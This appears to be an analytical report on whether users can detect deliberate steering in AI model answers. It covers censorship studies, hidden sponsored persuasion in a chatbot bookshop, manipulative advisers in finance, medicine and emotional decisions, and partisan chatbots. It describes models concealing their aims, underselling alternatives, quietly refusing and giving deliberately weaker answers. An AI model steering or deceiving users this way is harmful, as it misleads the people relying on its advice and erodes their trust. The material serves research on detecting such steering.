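# Can users detect deliberate steering in AI answers, and what follows for trust

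## What counts as deliberate steering, and what detecting it requires

Deliberate steering here means intentionally shaping a model's answers toward an aim that nobody has told the user about. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on large language models, which learn to produce text from a vast body of existing text. The company that builds or runs an assistant then shapes its answers, mostly for purposes no user would object to, such as politeness or accuracy. But a government that wants silence about a massacre, or a retailer that wants its own brand recommended, can use the same methods.

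The definition excludes unintended bias and disclosed steering. An assistant may lean left or right because its training text did. That bias may matter just as much to the reader, but nobody intended it. If a shop's chatbot says that it recommends only the shop's own goods, customers can take that into account.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the ChatGPT maker's models should behave, gives a usable list of steering methods under the rule "Don't have an agenda": psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, selectively emphasizing or omitting viewpoints, and refusing to engage with controversial topics. The rule forbids the assistant from having its own agenda, but not from following a business customer's. In one example, a developer building on the model instructs it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user then asks whether it believes in affirmative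 action. OpenAI approves a reply that says "No" and argues against the policy, and treats a balanced reply as a violation. It acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction, says that some forms of intentional deception break its usage policies, and holds ChatGPT itself to a stricter standard. For the user, however, the answer is deliberate steering regardless of who ordered it.

### One question, five answers

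In another example, OpenAI gives three replies to the question "What's the story of Tiananmen Square?" and approves only the first. That reply describes the pro-democracy protests and the massacre of 1989, and adds that discussion of them remains heavily censored in China. In the second, the assistant apologises that the matter is beyond its current scope and suggests another subject. The third describes a square in the heart of Beijing, the founding of the People's Republic in 1949, the parades and the monuments, but leaves out the events of 1989.

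Two more replies are easy to imagine. One covers the students, the hunger strike, the declaration of martial law and the army clearing the square, but omits that anyone died. The other mentions the deaths in half a sentence, followed by four paragraphs on the earlier disorder and the prosperity that came later.

Four of these replies fall short of a full answer. The apology is an open refusal, since it states that the system is declining to answer. The tour of the monuments is a quiet refusal, which declines without saying so. The account that leaves out the deaths is an omission. The account that mentions them but gives them little prominence is a slant, meaning one-sided selection, framing or emphasis in an answer that still looks responsive. Topic suppression is the repeated avoidance or omission of the same subject by any of these techniques.

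Quiet refusals take more forms than the example suggests. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models to repeat Wikipedia articles word for word, so that any departure from the original would be visible. The models sometimes gave a "neutral" summary instead of the text, left out passages, or agreed to repeat the whole text and then stopped partway. DeepSeek's model, given a passage about Taiwan, returned a different one that described the island as an "inalienable part of China".

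An answer can also be worse than it needed to be. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave, asks Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short. The blogger thezvi quotes this passage in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* and calls it a good rule. The passage warns against "deceptively sandbagging", which means deliberately giving a lower-quality response while implying that it is the best available. This is almost exactly the distinction between an open and a quiet refusal, since Claude may keep its reasons to itself as long as it is open about not helping.

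Not all researchers draw the line there. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) divide censorship into "hard" and "soft", and count wholly off-topic replies as hard, along with explicit refusals. The tour of the monuments and the apology would therefore both be hard censorship. This grouping is reasonable for measuring what a model withholds, but less helpful for asking what a user can detect. Any reader can tell from the apology that something is missing, but only readers who already know what happened in 1989 can tell from the tour. The omission is even harder to detect because nothing in the answer looks odd. A slant is visible in the answer's proportions and adjectives, but a reader needs some idea of what fair proportions would be to recognize it.

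In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that prints its reasoning before its answer, on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. Twelve topics (1.9%) produced an error message or a blank. Another 72 (11.1%) produced an answer containing none of the topic's key terms, although the printed reasoning had used at least one of them. This measure is crude, because an answer can address a topic without using its key terms. Still, an observer who counted only errors and blanks would have missed six in seven of the cases that Qiu and colleagues classed as censorship.

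### Where the steering enters

There are at least six points where steering can enter. The first is the training data, where someone chooses which texts the model learns from and which to remove. The second is later training, where the company rewards some kinds of answer and discourages others. Changes at these two stages become part of the model itself, so they remain wherever it is used. When a company publishes its model for anyone to download, as DeepSeek does, other firms can build products on it and unknowingly pass on the restrictions, a danger that Qiu and colleagues call "censorship leakage".

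The remaining four points lie outside the model. An operator can write the aim into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user usually never sees. This method takes the least effort, and an operator can change the text in a minute. An external filter, which is separate software, can block a question or remove an answer, as happens in Chinese chat services. If the assistant searches the web, whoever selects or ranks the pages it retrieves can change the answer without touching the model. Finally, a product can send certain questions to a different model without changing the name shown on the screen.

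These routes produce different evidence, which is partly why Noels and colleagues sort refusals into three kinds. An error message, or a canned text that appears word for word in reply to clearly different questions, probably comes from a filter. A refusal that the model writes anew probably comes from its training, and because models pick their words partly at random, it may appear on one attempt and not on the next. A user cannot tell from a single polite refusal whether it is canned or newly written, and would have to compare many.

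The companies' promises also apply to particular points where steering can enter. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) restates a commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in the company's own products, such as ChatGPT, and says that the company intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue. Nobody can check either commitment from inside a conversation. The document also notes that the specification describes the model and not the entire product, which has other layers, including memory, monitoring and policy enforcement.

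### Noticing, identifying, attributing

Detecting steering can mean noticing, identifying or attributing it. Users notice when something seems off, such as a reply about Tiananmen Square that reads like a brochure. They identify the problem when they can say what the answer favours or lacks, in this case the events of 1989. They attribute it when they establish that someone intended it. A user can notice that something is off without identifying what it is, or can do both and still be wrong about whether it was intended.

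Intent is the hardest of the three because many innocent causes can produce the same text. Noels and colleagues note in a footnote that intent is often impossible to assess in such studies, so they use the word "censorship" whether or not anyone intended it. One innocent cause is training data, since a model that learns from censored text can reproduce the gaps in it without anyone at the company intending it. They cite earlier work by Ahmed and Knockel, who found that even Western models avoided topics banned in China when the question was in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, but not when it was in Traditional Chinese. Another cause is lack of knowledge. Some of the refusals that Noels and colleagues collected came from models that apparently did not recognise the politician in question.

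A refusal may also come from fear of being sued. When Dai and colleagues asked GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to repeat the Wikipedia article on the "Weinstein effect", which names people accused of sexual harassment or assault, it declined on the ground that the allegations could be defamatory and offered a neutral overview instead. A company worried about libel would produce that reply, but so would one that wanted to shield powerful men, and the wording doesn't show which motive is behind it. The reason given for a refusal may not be the real one, either. GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model, declined to repeat the article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China on the ground that it was too long. The article was long, but Dai and colleagues counted more than 380 instances in which the same model had repeated longer ones.

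Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to separate political censorship from ordinary safety refusals. They extracted the topics from politically sensitive prompts and asked each model only whether it could answer questions about those topics. They reasoned that because this question is harmless, any remaining refusals must be censorship. The refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 37.4% to 7%, which shows that most of its refusals depended on how the prompt was worded. The remaining 7% is harder to interpret, because a crude safety rule that reacts to a word like "massacre" would also refuse the harmless question, even if nobody intended political censorship.

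Attribution therefore tends to rest on evidence from outside the conversation, such as a leaked system prompt, a regulation or an employee's account. A published standard helps somewhat, and OpenAI argues that a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. If ChatGPT gave the brochure reply about Tiananmen Square, a user could at least show that the reply broke the announced rule. That would not settle whether OpenAI intended it, since the company also says that training can teach unintended behaviour.

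### The missing comparison

These difficulties are greatest for users, because they never see the answer the same system would have given without the steering and so can't compare it with the one they received. Dai and colleagues contrast this with a search engine, which at least returns a list of sources, so a reader can notice when the third result disagrees with the first. An assistant returns a single text, often with no sources.

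An auditor cannot see the unsteered answer either, but can build a substitute for it. One way is to use paired prompts that are identical except for one feature, such as a politician's name, so that a consistent difference between the answers must come from that feature. Another is to compare models. Noels and colleagues collected descriptions of 2,371 political figures from 14 models and counted an omission whenever a model left out something, such as an accusation of war crimes, that at least 80% of the models mentioned. Varying the language can expose differences like the one between the two Chinese scripts. Repeating a test over time catches changes, and Dai and colleagues tested their chat models on the same 3,121 Wikipedia articles every two weeks. If a model prints its reasoning, an auditor can also compare the reasoning with the answer, as Qiu and colleagues did.

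Each of these stand-ins can mislead. Agreement among models measures what is usual, not what is true, so it misses any fact that they all leave out. It can also penalise models that differ from the rest, and Noels and colleagues warn that their mostly Western panel may overstate the omissions of non-Western models. Repeated testing shows when a policy changed but can't reveal steering that was there from the start. Answers may differ between languages because of what people have written in each, without anyone intending it. The printed reasoning may also have been shaped. Qiu and colleagues found that DeepSeek's reasoning and answers on historical topics agreed closely, although their other measures showed censorship on about a quarter of those topics. They suggest that the reasoning and answers may have drifted from the question together.

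Ordinary users can do some of this themselves by asking a second assistant the same question, or by swapping the names in the question and asking again. But they have to suspect something first, and a well-written answer gives them little reason to.

### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Measuring how well people detect steering takes two numbers. Suppose researchers show people a mix of steered and unsteered answers and ask whether someone steered each one. The hit rate is the share of steered answers that people report as steered. The false-alarm rate is the share of unsteered answers that they report as steered. The hit rate alone isn't enough, because a person who reports every answer as steered has a hit rate of 100%.

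The same holds for automated measures, and the second number often has less evidence behind it. Qiu and colleagues included 20 neutral topics, such as the blockage of the Suez Canal in 2021, and their method flagged none of them. That is reassuring, but the sample is small. If the method wrongly flagged one ordinary topic in nine, roughly the share it flagged among the sensitive ones, it would still flag none of 20 about one time in ten. Their graded scores, which measured how many of a topic's words carried over from the reasoning to the answer, give firmer support, because sensitive topics scored lower than neutral ones by a statistically significant margin.

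Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The measure assumes that every answer arouses some suspicion in the reader, and that steered answers arouse more on average. It also assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for steered and unsteered answers, and that the reader reports steering whenever suspicion passes a personal threshold. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The result, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. At 0, the reader cannot tell steered from unsteered answers. At 1, a reader with no bias towards either verdict judges about 69% of answers correctly, and at 3 about 93%.

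The measure d′ separates readers' ability to detect steering from their readiness to report it. A suspicious reader might report 80% of steered answers and 40% of unsteered ones, which gives a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.1. A trusting reader might report only 38% of steered answers and 8% of unsteered ones, which gives −0.31 − (−1.41), also about 1.1. The suspicious reader's hit rate is about twice as high because they report steering more readily, even though both readers are equally able to tell steered answers from unsteered ones.

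Neither rate answers what a company, a journalist or a worried user most wants to know, which is how likely a reported bias is to be real. That depends also on the base rate, the share of all answers that are in fact steered. Bayes' rule puts the three together:

chance that a report is right = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

A hypothetical example shows how much the base rate matters. Suppose users read 10,000 answers, of which 200 (2%) are steered. The users detect steering far better than chance, with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, for a d′ of about 1.5. They report 120 of the steered answers and 980 of the 9,800 honest ones, so only about 11% of their 1,100 reports are correct. The other 80 steered answers go unreported.

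If 30% of the answers were steered, the same users would be right in 72% of their reports. The break-even point, at which half the reports are right, is a base rate of about 14%. The base rate depends on the topic and the assistant. It is high when an assistant whose operator works under a censorship law describes Tiananmen Square, but not when an assistant gives a pasta recipe. Reports also become less informative when steering is better hidden, because the hit rate falls toward the false-alarm rate. When the two rates are equal, a report doesn't change the odds that an answer was steered.

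Reports from several users can make up for some of this. In the invented case, each report multiplies the odds of steering by six, the ratio of 60% to 10%. If three people examine the same answer and all report it, the chance that it is steered rises from 2% to about 82%. But this calculation assumes that they judge independently, and they may not. Three supporters of the same party who dislike the same accurate sentence will all report it, and the second and third reports then add almost no evidence.

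## Shopping and advice chatbots with a hidden aim

In ordinary use, nobody outside the company knows which answers have a hidden aim, but researchers running an experiment do because they wrote the instructions. They can secretly instruct an assistant to promote a product, count how many people choose it, and then ask those people whether they noticed anything. Shopping suits such tests because the aim is concrete, so researchers can check whether a participant picked the promoted product and whether they can name it afterwards.

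In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose one book to keep from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. They recruited the readers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Most participants knew the technology well, and about three in four used an AI assistant at least a few times a week. Software randomly selected one in five of the displayed books to be sponsored, and most versions of the experiment didn't tell shoppers about this. A shopper immune to promotion would therefore choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

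### Five versions of a bookshop

Each participant used one of five versions of the shop. The search version showed ten books on an ordinary results page, with the two sponsored ones at the top. In the four chat versions, participants described what they wanted to a chatbot, which fetched the five closest matches from the catalogue, one of them sponsored. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models of early 2026: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the models in how often shoppers chose sponsored books.

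In the plain chat version the sponsored book came first, but all five books kept their catalogue descriptions. In the persuasion version the model wrote the descriptions itself, and the researchers used a system prompt to instruct it to "strongly nudge the user to select sponsored products" and never to reveal that it was doing so. The labelled version kept the persuasion, but the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled each of those books "Sponsored". The concealed version had no warning or labels, and its prompt also included an instruction to keep users from noticing, for instance by making all the descriptions about equally long.

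After choosing, participants answered a yes-or-no question about whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then went through a list of all the books they had seen and picked the ones the shop seemed to favour.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Sponsored share of the books named by those who reported bias | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
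| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Plain chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. The jump came when the model was instructed to sell. Salvi and colleagues ran the versions in the last two rows in February 2026, two weeks after the other three, so participants were not randomly assigned between the two batches. But both batches came from the same website under the same rules, and a two-week delay seems unlikely to explain gaps this large.

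### Who noticed

The accuracy score in the last column reflects both how many participants reported bias and how accurately they named the sponsored books. A participant who reported bias scores the percentage of their named books that were sponsored, so someone who names two books, one of them sponsored, scores 50%. Anyone who reported no bias scores zero. Each version's score is the average over all its participants, which is close to the product of the previous two columns. In the persuasion version, 22.3% × 80.1% gives 17.9%.

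The score of 17.9% is low mainly because most shoppers didn't notice the steering. Of the 404 people in the persuasion version, 314 reported nothing and scored zero. Among the other 90, four in five of the books they named were sponsored, compared with the one in five expected from picking at random. The score penalises wrong names but not missing ones, so a participant who saw four sponsored books and named only one of them still scores 100%.

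Steering was probably easier to identify here than it would be in most conversations. A suspicious shopper could compare five descriptions side by side, and in the persuasion version the sponsored book's description was on average 67 words longer than the others. Someone reading a single account of Tiananmen Square has no other accounts to compare it with.

It is less clear why so few people became suspicious. One likely reason is that the sponsored book was a good match. The software picked it at random from the titles closest to the shopper's request, and participants in the persuasion version were about as confident as everyone else that their choice suited them. Most people also expect a bookseller to be enthusiastic about a relevant book.

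### The missing honest shop

All five versions promoted something, so the experiment cannot show how many participants would have reported bias in a shop that favoured no book.

The plain chat version is the nearest substitute for a chatbot with no promotion, since it promoted books only through their order, and 10.7% of its users reported bias. If we treat that as the false-alarm rate, d′ is about 0.5 for the persuasion version, 0.2 for the concealed version and 1.0 for the labelled one. On the same assumption, a complaint about the persuasion version roughly doubles the odds that the shop is steering. If half of all shopping assistants steered this way, one complaint would raise the chance from 50% to about 68%. For concealed persuasion, it would rise only to about 58%, and even that may be too high, because the difference between that version's 14.6% report rate and the plain version's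 10.7% could be due to chance.

The plain chat version is an imperfect substitute for a neutral shop. People who complained about it named sponsored books 37.6% of the time, somewhat more often than expected by chance, so a few of them may have noticed the ordering. In a neutral shop, the false-alarm rate could be lower and the d′ values a little higher, but those values would still be far too low for one shopper's judgment to be strong evidence.

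### What hiding costs the seller

Instructing the chatbot to hide its aim worked, but it also reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 61.2% to 40.7%. Chance alone would produce 20%, so concealment cut the effect by about half.

To find out why, Salvi and colleagues defined eleven selling techniques and had three other models label every description in the conversations. In the persuasion version, almost all descriptions of sponsored books used superlatives and emotional language. The chatbots also tied the sponsored book to the shopper's stated tastes and made claims about its reception that nobody could verify from the catalogue, though outright false claims were rare. They made the other four books less appealing by adding caveats or describing them in a flat line that gave no reason to read them.

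Playing down the alternatives seems to have mattered most. Shoppers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model hedged about the alternatives or undersold them, and tying the book to the shopper's tastes had the third-strongest association. These are correlations, since the models chose their own techniques and may have used more of them on hesitant shoppers. But they fit how the models behaved when they concealed their selling. The models nearly stopped giving the alternatives flat descriptions and used personal appeals about half as often. Once Salvi and colleagues accounted for the techniques and the style of the descriptions, the gap between open and concealed selling almost disappeared.

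A company that wants to stay unnoticed therefore gives up some influence, though not all of it. Even the concealed version sold far more sponsored books than the plain chat did. Underselling is also hard for shoppers to catch, because the evidence is in the books the chatbot passed over quickly. It is a slant in the strict sense, since the chatbot includes every book and distorts only how much attention each one gets.

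In both unlabelled persuasion versions, the prompt included an assurance that participants had consented to deception and would learn the truth afterwards. The experiment therefore shows what the five models could do when they complied, but it is weaker evidence that they would obey a real shop that gave the same order without that assurance.

### Labels and warnings

Disclosure, the obvious remedy, did little here. With a warning at the start and a label on every promoted book, 55.5% of participants still chose a sponsored one. The drop of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant. After correction for multiple comparisons, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so disclosure may help modestly but would not solve the problem. The model occasionally used the label to present sponsorship as a sign of quality. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete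 Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* suggests that warnings about political slant may do no better.

The labelled version also casts doubt on whether the question measured what participants noticed. All participants in that version had been warned, and the labels stayed on the screen throughout, yet 60% said they had noticed no bias. Some presumably paid no attention. Others must have seen the labels and decided that announced promotion is not bias, or that the chatbot's advice was sound anyway. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people registered the label without applying it to the chatbot's arguments. If so, some people who answered "no" in the unlabelled versions may also have recognised a sales pitch but not called it bias. In that case, the 22.3% figure understates how many people noticed, by an amount that can't be calculated from these data.

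### After the truth came out

Participants could keep their book or take a dollar. They decided once before learning what the experiment was about and again after the researchers told them which books were sponsored. In the first decision, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had convinced people rather than just pressured them, since people who were only pressured should have given up their books more readily.

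The debriefing lowered the share keeping the book by 5.2 percentage points in both the persuasion and concealed versions, 5.0 in the labelled version and 3.2 in the plain chat. The share fell by 1.2 points in the search version, which could be chance.

Those percentages are shares of all participants, most of whom had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. Of the roughly 152 people in the persuasion version who had kept their book, 26 changed their minds, about one in six. In the search version, about one in thirteen did. Some of the 152 had chosen an unsponsored book, so the debriefing gave them little reason to reconsider. Learning about the steering therefore affected the people it concerned more than a five-point drop suggests. Most of them still kept the book, which was reasonable because the sponsored titles were chosen at random and were no worse than the rest.

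The drop in the labelled version is harder to explain away. Those participants knew from the start that the chatbot was promoting some of the books, yet the debriefing changed as many minds among them as among those who had not known. They evidently learned something from a full account of the chatbot's behaviour that they had not learned from the label.

### Adverts inside chatbot replies

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) described an earlier experiment that pointed to the same conclusion. It used a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and worked product mentions into its replies. For each topic of conversation, the software picked one of ten products or brands and passed it to the model along with a profile of the user inferred from the chat. A request to plan a trip might produce an itinerary that favoured one travel company. The 179 participants used a version without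 adverts, one with unlabelled adverts, or one with adverts and a disclosure in the corner of the screen.

Even among people given the disclosure, 49.15% noticed no adverts. If that group was about a third of the sample, or some 60 people, the figure could be off by 13 percentage points in either direction. Tang and colleagues report that people generally noticed the products but did not necessarily think of them as adverts, which resembles the puzzle in the bookshop. Very few people clicked on the disclosure. Several asked the chatbot about the adverts, which is natural in a conversation but means relying on a system that may itself be suspect.

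The ratings give a company little reason to disclose adverts. Participants found replies with unlabelled adverts more credible and more helpful than replies with no adverts. When the adverts were disclosed, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive.

Commercial AI products already carry adverts. Google put them into its AI search summaries in 2024, and by that year Microsoft's Copilot and Quora's Poe were using people's chat history to personalise adverts. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called them a last resort. The company said that the adverts would be labelled, would appear below the answer and would not influence it.

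That format differs from all the persuasion versions of the bookshop, where the model that gave the advice was also the seller, and a label on one book could not show the shopper which sentences were sales talk. A separate box is much easier to label clearly. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar separation. The model first writes its answer without adverts, and the system then inserts finished ones between the paragraphs, so the company can check each advert beforehand and mark exactly where it begins and ends. The paper connects this marking to a policy of the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission. Under that policy, an advert is deceptive if consumers cannot recognise it as one and therefore take it for independent advice.

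A label on a box shows only that the box is paid for, not whether the advertiser also influenced the text above it, which is what people seem to worry about. Xu and colleagues surveyed 48 people in April 2025, and 64.6% called adverts in chatbot replies unacceptable. More than a third of the comments raised concerns about trust and objectivity, including the fear of hidden adverts that readers would never notice. The sample is small, but the bookshop results suggest that the fear is well founded.

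### Advisers that work against the user

The user lost little in the bookshop, because the sponsored book was as good as the others. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested what happens when the hidden aim is to make people choose badly. Each of their 233 participants worked through either three imagined financial decisions (about a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop) or three emotional ones (about low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work).

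Every decision had one good option and three worse ones. For purchases, a worse option might be a pre-order for a product that probably did not exist, a model far over budget, or a cheap device with a subscription that made it cost more in the end. For decisions about coping with a problem, the worse options were avoiding it, venting and self-blame. Participants rated the four options, talked to an adviser for at least ten turns and then rated them again.

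All the advisers ran on GPT-4o and knew the participant's personality profile. The neutral one had instructions to serve the user. A second adviser had a hidden aim, in the form of a points system: 100 points for bringing the user to one particular bad option, 50 for either of the other two and none for the good one. A third had the same aim plus a list of established manipulation tactics, such as charm, guilt and urgency. The table gives the figures from the results section of the preprint. (Its abstract has slightly different ones for financial switches to a worse option, 35.8% with the neutral adviser and 62.3% with the hidden aim.)

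| | Neutral adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a worse option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Financial: found the adviser helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Financial: mentioned a possible ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional: switched to a worse option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
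| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Emotional: found the adviser helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Emotional: mentioned a possible ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The study appeared in *PNAS* in September 2026 with a somewhat different analysis. According to a medical commentator's blog summary, Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the hidden aim multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight. The shift was up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and up to 20 for emotional ones. The helpfulness ratings are nearly the same as in the preprint.

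Sabour and colleagues conclude from those ratings that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation, but people can find an adviser helpful and still suspect its motives. The ratings do show that satisfaction is a poor way to detect a hidden aim, since for emotional decisions participants rated the adviser with the hidden aim and the neutral one almost identically.

The mentions of ulterior motives are better evidence, and they can be compared with a group whose adviser had no hidden aim, which the bookshop study lacked. Almost nobody in that group voiced suspicion, so false alarms were rare, but few people whose adviser did have a hidden aim voiced it either. The researchers had not asked about motives, so others may have had doubts that they never wrote down. Each group had only about 39 members, so 13.2% is five people and 28.9% is eleven.

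Giving the adviser a list of tactics did not lead to more switches to worse options, but the share of participants who were suspicious doubled in the financial decisions. The groups were small, so the doubling may be due to chance. It is consistent with the bookshop results, though, where the models that sold hardest also drew the most complaints. A hidden aim seems to be enough to steer users, and adding the tactics may mostly make users more suspicious.

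More than a quarter of the people who talked to the neutral adviser, which was meant to help them, then moved to a worse financial option. A bad decision after talking to a chatbot is therefore poor evidence of steering.

### Tactics and changes of mind

If the tricks add so little, looking for them may be the wrong way to detect steering. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a data set called PUPPET. In the study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain discussed an everyday question with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing or whether companies can be trusted with personal data. In some conversations the model had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the user dependent on it or selling a premium product. In others it had a benign hidden aim, such as pointing out cheaper options, or no hidden aim at all. Participants rated their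 agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

Shen and colleagues then took the prompts from four existing methods for detecting manipulation or deception in text and had GPT-4o use them to score every conversation. They compared the scores with how far each participant's belief had moved. Eight of the nine scores had practically no relation to the change. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of 0.14, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The scores therefore gave little indication of which conversations had shifted participants' beliefs.

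Part of this may be noise. Beliefs moved by only 3.3 points on average, with wide variation, and many participants barely moved, so a detector had little to find. The scores also came from a single model. Yet when the researchers asked four models to predict each person's final rating directly, predicted and actual change correlated at about 0.4. The conversations evidently contained some information about who would change their mind. However, the predicting models had an advantage because they also saw each participant's first rating, and someone who starts at 95 has little room to go up.

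The detectors in PUPPET were programs, so the result does not measure what users notice. It does bear on the common advice to watch for flattery, pressure and false urgency. Sabour and colleagues found that such tactics did not reliably add to the effect of a hidden aim. In the bookshop, the techniques most closely associated with a sale were faint praise and small caveats about the other books, which a user watching for pressure would not have been looking for.

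### Would people notice if it mattered more?

An obvious objection to all three experiments is that participants had little reason to be careful. In the bookshop experiment, about two thirds preferred a dollar to a book, though the books' average price was $7.40. Sabour and colleagues used imaginary decisions and imaginary money. Shen and colleagues excluded high-stakes topics to protect their participants. People spending their own savings might examine the advice more carefully.

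They might also act differently from what they report. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. They judged the chatbot more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but their donations were no different. The chatbot had no hidden aim, so the study did not test steering, but it does show that rating an adviser more highly need not change what people do. This is a reason to give the actual choices in the bookshop more weight than ratings of imagined ones.

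The best answer to the objection comes from a study of doctors. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) gave 225 physicians from 42 countries anonymised cases from neurocritical care, a field they all worked in. Each physician made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions with help from the same model in two modes, one instructed to steer them to the correct option and the other to a harmful one. No patients were at risk, but the participants were experts making the kind of decisions their work requires.

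With the well-behaved assistant, 2% of the decisions were harmful, compared with 49% with the hostile one. Experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the hostile assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. About a quarter did find something odd, which is close to the 22.3% in the bookshop, although the questions were different. Only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation, even though all of them had also used the well-behaved assistant and could have compared the two.

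These results also weaken the worry about relying on online panels, where people paid to answer surveys may hurry. The median participant finished the whole bookshop study in about 11 minutes. The physicians were a different population, and so were the specialists in another study. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, paired 50 specialists in data analysis with an AI agent. At each of several decisions, a coin toss determined which of two defensible methods the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know that it had been assigned a side. They went along with it 86% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Nobody was harmed, because both methods were respectable, but people who remember an agent's arguments as their own will not report that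 it steered them.

Asking participants after the conversation can also bias the result in either direction. In the bookshop experiment, some may have forgotten a passing doubt by the time they were asked. But the question itself suggests that there might have been something to notice, and nobody asks it outside an experiment. Participants also earned nothing for a correct answer. An experiment that interrupted the conversation, or paid people for catching the assistant out, might find better detection, but its participants would then be looking for steering while they shopped.

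The largest gap in the evidence is the effect of time. Each participant in the bookshop had one session with one assistant, and the researchers had asked them not to look up the books elsewhere. Real customers can read reviews, try a competitor and find out a month later that the fitness tracker needs a subscription. They may grow wary, as many people have with search adverts, or they may come to rely on an assistant that has repeatedly been right. Salvi and colleagues consider both possible, but an 11-minute experiment cannot show which will happen.

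## Partisan chatbots and slanted writing suggestions

Political slant is harder to test than a sales pitch, because nobody can check whether a voter's opinion on zoning law is right. Experiments therefore compare the opinions of people who used a slanted assistant with those of people who used a neutral one, or none, and treat the difference as the effect of the slant. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) included a neutral chatbot and asked its users the same question about bias as everyone else. This makes it possible to estimate how often users wrongly report bias, which the bookshop experiment did not allow.

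### A chatbot with a party

Fisher and colleagues recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States and told them only that they would be using AI language models. Each participant talked to one of three versions of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The researchers added a hidden instruction before every message, telling the model to respond as a "radical right US Republican", a "radical left US Democrat" or a neutral citizen, and to avoid words that would reveal its side, such as "conservative" or "liberal". They had also tried "far right" but preferred "radical", partly because it hid the slant better.

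The first task used topics on which few people have firm opinions. The conservative topics were covenant marriage, which requires counselling beforehand and restricts divorce, and unilateralism, which means acting abroad without regard to other states. The liberal ones were the Lacey Act of 1900, which penalises trafficking in wildlife and plants, and zoning for multifamily housing. Participants rated their agreement with one statement on a conservative topic and one on a liberal topic, exchanged at least three messages with the chatbot about each, and rated the statements again. Most used the chatbot like a search engine, and four in five began by asking what the topic was.

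The table shows how far each partisan chatbot moved opinions compared with the neutral one. Plus signs mark conservative shifts, and minus signs mark liberal shifts.

| | Liberal chatbot | Conservative chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats on conservative causes | −0.85 | +0.98 |
| Republicans on conservative causes | −0.79 | +0.19 (not significant) |
| Democrats on liberal causes | +0.01 (not significant) | +1.44 |
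| Republicans on liberal causes | +0.20 (not significant) | +1.42 |

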